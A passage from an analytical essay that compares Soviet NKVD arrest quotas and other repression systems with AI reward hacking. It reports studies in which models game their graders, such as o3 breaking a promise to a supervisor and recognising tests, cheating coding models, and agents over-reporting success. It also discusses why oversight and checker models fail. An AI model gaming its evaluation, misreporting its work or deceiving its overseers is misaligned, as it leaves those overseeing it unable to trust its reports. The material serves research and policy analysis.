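Even a perfectly loyal AI enforcer would need a way to identify the ruler's opponents. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubt that AI will solve this problem for autocrats. A democratic government learns when it is wrong, however imperfectly, from elections, protests and a free press. An autocrat has suppressed most of these signals, so an AI system trained on his government's data may simply reproduce what his officials already believe. He may trust the answer more because it came from a computer, and his next decision produces more data of the same kind.

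The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. People who fear punishment hide their views, so their writing contains less information that AI can use to learn to recognise dissent. Yang found that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought. More data did not easily fix this, although data from freer countries helped.

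Identifying future rebels is probably harder than censorship, because censors can read the text they are judging, while police have to infer intentions. Fear distorts some data much less than it distorts speech, though. A frightened man may praise the government online, but he still has to buy petrol and sleep somewhere. The IJOP collected this kind of information, which could show where somebody was but was a poor guide to whether he would ever support violence.

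### Rules, classifiers and agents

How a machine might game a quota depends on its type. Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, while Lavender, according to Abraham, was a trained classifier.

| | How it selects people | Typical failure | Can it game a quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Applies a condition that somebody wrote | The condition is a bad proxy | No, but officials can loosen the condition |
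| Trained classifier | Scores people by their resemblance to past cases | It has learned a misleading pattern | Not in use, but officials can lower the threshold |
| Goal-pursuing agent | Chooses whom to pursue, what to look for and what to report | It raises its score without serving the aim | Yes, if its training or instructions favour the number |

A classifier can learn the wrong thing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, and so could fail to recognise them against other backgrounds. A classifier trained on NKVD files might learn to recognise people whom officers found easy to arrest. But it would have no information that a district was 300 names short of its quota, and no way to act on it.

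An AI agent told to find 1,000 enemies in a district that had 200 could keep searching old records for offences or interpret ambiguous remarks as threats. Of the three types, only an agent could invent an offence to suit each prisoner's job, as the officers in Kuntsevo did.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a formal definition of reward hacking. Let x be the situation and y what the AI system does. The true objective, r*(x, y), measures how good the result is by the developers' real standards, which nobody can fully observe. Training therefore uses a proxy reward, r̃(x, y), built from human ratings, another AI's judgements or automatic tests. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

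Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the system towards actions that raise r̃ and lower r*. An imperfect proxy does not always cause this. If r̃ and r* always rank the possible actions in the same order, the action with the highest proxy reward is also the best one.

In a hypothetical campaign, an agent earns one point of r̃ for each person it flags. The ruler's true objective, r*, gains one point for each real opponent flagged and loses a quarter of a point for each harmless person, because the ruler loses a worker and may anger that person's relatives. The agent starts with the people against whom it has the best evidence.

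| People flagged (r̃) | Real opponents | Harmless people | True value to the ruler (r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 75 |
| 300 | 140 | 160 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 820 | −25 |

As the number of people the agent flags rises from 100 to 300, both measures rise. From 300 to 1,000, the agent's score more than triples, but the ruler ends up worse off than if the agent had flagged nobody.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why training tends to find such actions. A proxy usually works best on the kinds of behaviour its designers had seen, but strong optimisation pushes a system towards unfamiliar behaviour. A proxy may also give the same score to very different behaviour, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Similarly, an invented investigation may earn the same score as a real one and take less work.

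Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The ruler would need to measure r* to know that he should stop near 300, and he is using r̃ because he can't. They add that a system would not exactly satisfy even a perfectly specified objective, because it learns from limited data with limited computing power. They conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because harmful divergence is plausibly the default. A cautious ruler who didn't know the turning point could still stop early and accept missing some opponents. In 1937 Moscow instead usually raised a region's limit once the region had used it up.

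### Why an agent neglects what nobody measures

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI. They assume that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. They also assume diminishing returns, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

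The principal gives each quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality with a weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the principal's real priorities. The agent then acts as if the weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Unmeasured qualities lose the largest share of their true weight because no reward offsets the loss. The agent therefore puts less effort into them than the principal would choose, and the principal gets a worse result than he could have had.

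The size of the loss depends on λ. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between producing names, which the ruler counts, and checking whether the people named are guilty, which he cannot measure. The ruler values both equally, all the weights are 1, and the output of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it.

| λ | Hours producing names | Hours checking guilt | Value to the ruler (best possible = 100) |
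|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 39 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 83 |

Some neglect occurs whenever λ is above zero, but the ruler would hardly notice it when λ is 0.2. Wang and Huang have proved that the distortion exists under their assumptions, but not that it is always serious. The proof does not apply if the evaluation covers every quality, and the neglect shrinks if work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

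They also consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the work as a whole, and reply that a single score contains too little information to control many qualities. This reply is weak because, in their own model, an agent that maximised a single score equal to the principal's true valuation would divide its effort perfectly. The harm comes from leaving a quality out of the score or giving it the wrong weight. A ruler who cannot tell who is guilty has to leave guilt out of the score or replace it with a proxy such as a confession.

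Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because evaluators also have to check how the tools work together. They assume that there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, where T is the number of tools and α is the share of pairs that interact. If half the pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 33 qualities and 100 tools create at least 2,575. An evaluator who could check five qualities per tool could check all 33 in the first case but at most 19 per cent in the second. An enforcement agent that combined phone, bank, travel and camera records would have many interacting pairs. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

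### Training that strengthens grader-pleasing

We cannot work out from theory how large λ is in a real system. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to it in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards as long as the developers and the grader agree, so the researchers had to make them disagree.

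Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy then wrote in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified that authority in most tests. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

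They then applied it to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. When the documents involved a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European Union law, the results changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

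| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They did show that it would mostly keep its word if honesty earned the reward. A ruler could safely use such an agent for any quality he could score. If he could score only arrests, telling it that he also wanted accuracy might make little difference.

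The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that involved falsifying reports. They also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style of code, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

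The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker on some of those tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked properly. Still, the simplest reading of the two studies is that reinforcement learning can strengthen grader-pleasing but does not always do so.

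### How unrewarded traits spread

Grader-pleasing can spread even if developers do not reward it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

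Suppose a model tries to please the grader in 20 per cent of its attempts. These attempts score 0.8 on average and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.56. Training rewards only the score, not the trait of trying to please the grader, and each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its average score divided by that round's overall average. The share of grader-pleasing attempts then rises to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 29 per cent, after one round and to about 96 per cent after ten.

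*Trait Hitchhiking* describes a simple simulation in which a trait was correlated with the quality of an action but left out of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. They report testing it on several models and training methods.

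*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Every environment reinforces a habit of working out what the grader rewards, while a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there. In the toy model, enough variety lets this habit dominate even if it was very rare at the start. An AI enforcement agent trained on tax fraud, border control and political cases might therefore learn what the three had in common, which could be how its superiors scored it.

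However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that AI systems will acquire such motives. For example, developers can make a model less likely to learn a general habit of defying instructions by telling it during training that a shortcut is allowed in that setting.

### How far the comparison with the NKVD holds

An NKVD chief could work out what might happen to him if he reported too few enemies, but an AI agent does not need to expect anything, because training has already changed how it behaves. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) suggests that threatening such agents or promising them rewards may achieve little. In 240 trials with two models on 60 office-type tasks, describing incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the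 cost. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of wording.

Training looks more like replacing officers. Colombian commanders removed officers who missed their quotas, and the NKVD chief in Omsk who supposedly objected to the limits lost his post. Over time, such removals fill a service with people who meet quotas, even if none of them has changed his mind. Training similarly selects among the behaviours of a single model, but over many more rounds.

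Unchecked reports cause the same problem with human and AI enforcers. In Su's model, an agent that receives a bonus for each success it reports does best by always reporting success if nobody checks its reports. Uman's interrogators were in almost the same position when they had to deliver 100 confessions a day.

Human officers differed from one another in ways that copies of a program would not. An inspector in Hongdong saved five villagers from execution, and a Colombian general dismissed a colonel whose men had murdered civilians. If every district ran the same program, a fault in it would affect the whole country at once. It would also be harder to notice, because no district's results would stand out.

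Machines may keep better records than the NKVD did, as the time stamps in Michigan showed. Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this record is incomplete. In tests designed to reveal whether models try to please their grader, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Some models also recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they expected the testers to approve of, which weakens the argument that a ruler could check a machine's loyalty beforehand.

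Dividing the work among several agents may not help. The members of a Soviet troika could each leave the hard questions to somebody else, and AI agents that shared a case might do the same if each assumed the evidence had already been checked. A ruler could make one agent responsible for catching mistakes, but that agent would have to be able to recognize them.

### If the machine understands what the ruler means

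One could reply that only crude machines have these problems. A capable language model can distinguish an order to find 1,000 enemies from permission to invent 800 of them. It could report that it had found only 200 and let the ruler decide whether it should continue. Fear of punishment would not deter it from sending this report, whereas an NKVD chief might have been arrested for doing so.

This would be a real improvement, and it is the best argument that AI could reduce slippage. But an enforcer can understand an intention and still not act on it. NKVD officers knew that a cook in Kuntsevo was not a spy, but they treated the cook as one anyway. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 recalled that company leaders would treat a broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke the promise.

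The ruler's intention may also be unclear, or worse than his order. In the autumn of 1937, Stalin asked for numbers, approved most requests for more executions and praised reports of mass arrests. An AI enforcer trying to infer his wishes could reasonably have concluded that he wanted more deaths and cared little who died. Chen Quanguo's order to round up everyone who should be rounded up would have posed a similar problem. An AI that interpreted such orders correctly might close the gap between ruler and enforcer and still kill or imprison enormous numbers of harmless people.

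If training also rewarded the agent for the ruler's approval, it might learn to tell him what he already believed. A ruler convinced he was surrounded by spies would probably rate a report of 1,000 spies higher than a report of none. The agent would then be catering to his opinion of the danger, which might not help him stay in power.

### Who could correct it

Somebody would have to notice the machine's mistakes, which requires a definition of a mistake. If an enemy is anyone the ruler considers one, only he can say when the machine is wrong. At 100 files a day, he would need 21 years to read as many cases as the troikas decided under Order 00447. He could instead read a random sample of 400 files and estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often he agreed with the machine's decisions. But if the machine had also written the files, he would be judging only whether its accusations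 sounded convincing.

If an enemy is defined as someone who would join a revolt, the definition no longer depends on the ruler's opinion, but he lacks the evidence to apply it. Even if he left a random group of flagged people free and watched them, he would not learn who would have joined a revolt that never happened.

The ruler might have a second AI system check the first. Suppose each system wrongly approves 10 per cent of the false accusations it reviews. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the second system is a copy of the first and makes the same errors, the figure stays at 10 per cent. A different model would help only if it were trained on different evidence, and in a dictatorship both might be trained on the same police files.

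Outsiders such as claimants in Michigan, priests in Colombia and Uyghurs abroad helped expose the errors of other agencies. Such people could also help expose an automated system's errors, since a sister or an employer often knows things about a suspect that no database contains. But a ruler who wanted their help would have to let them contradict his police safely, including some people the system had flagged.
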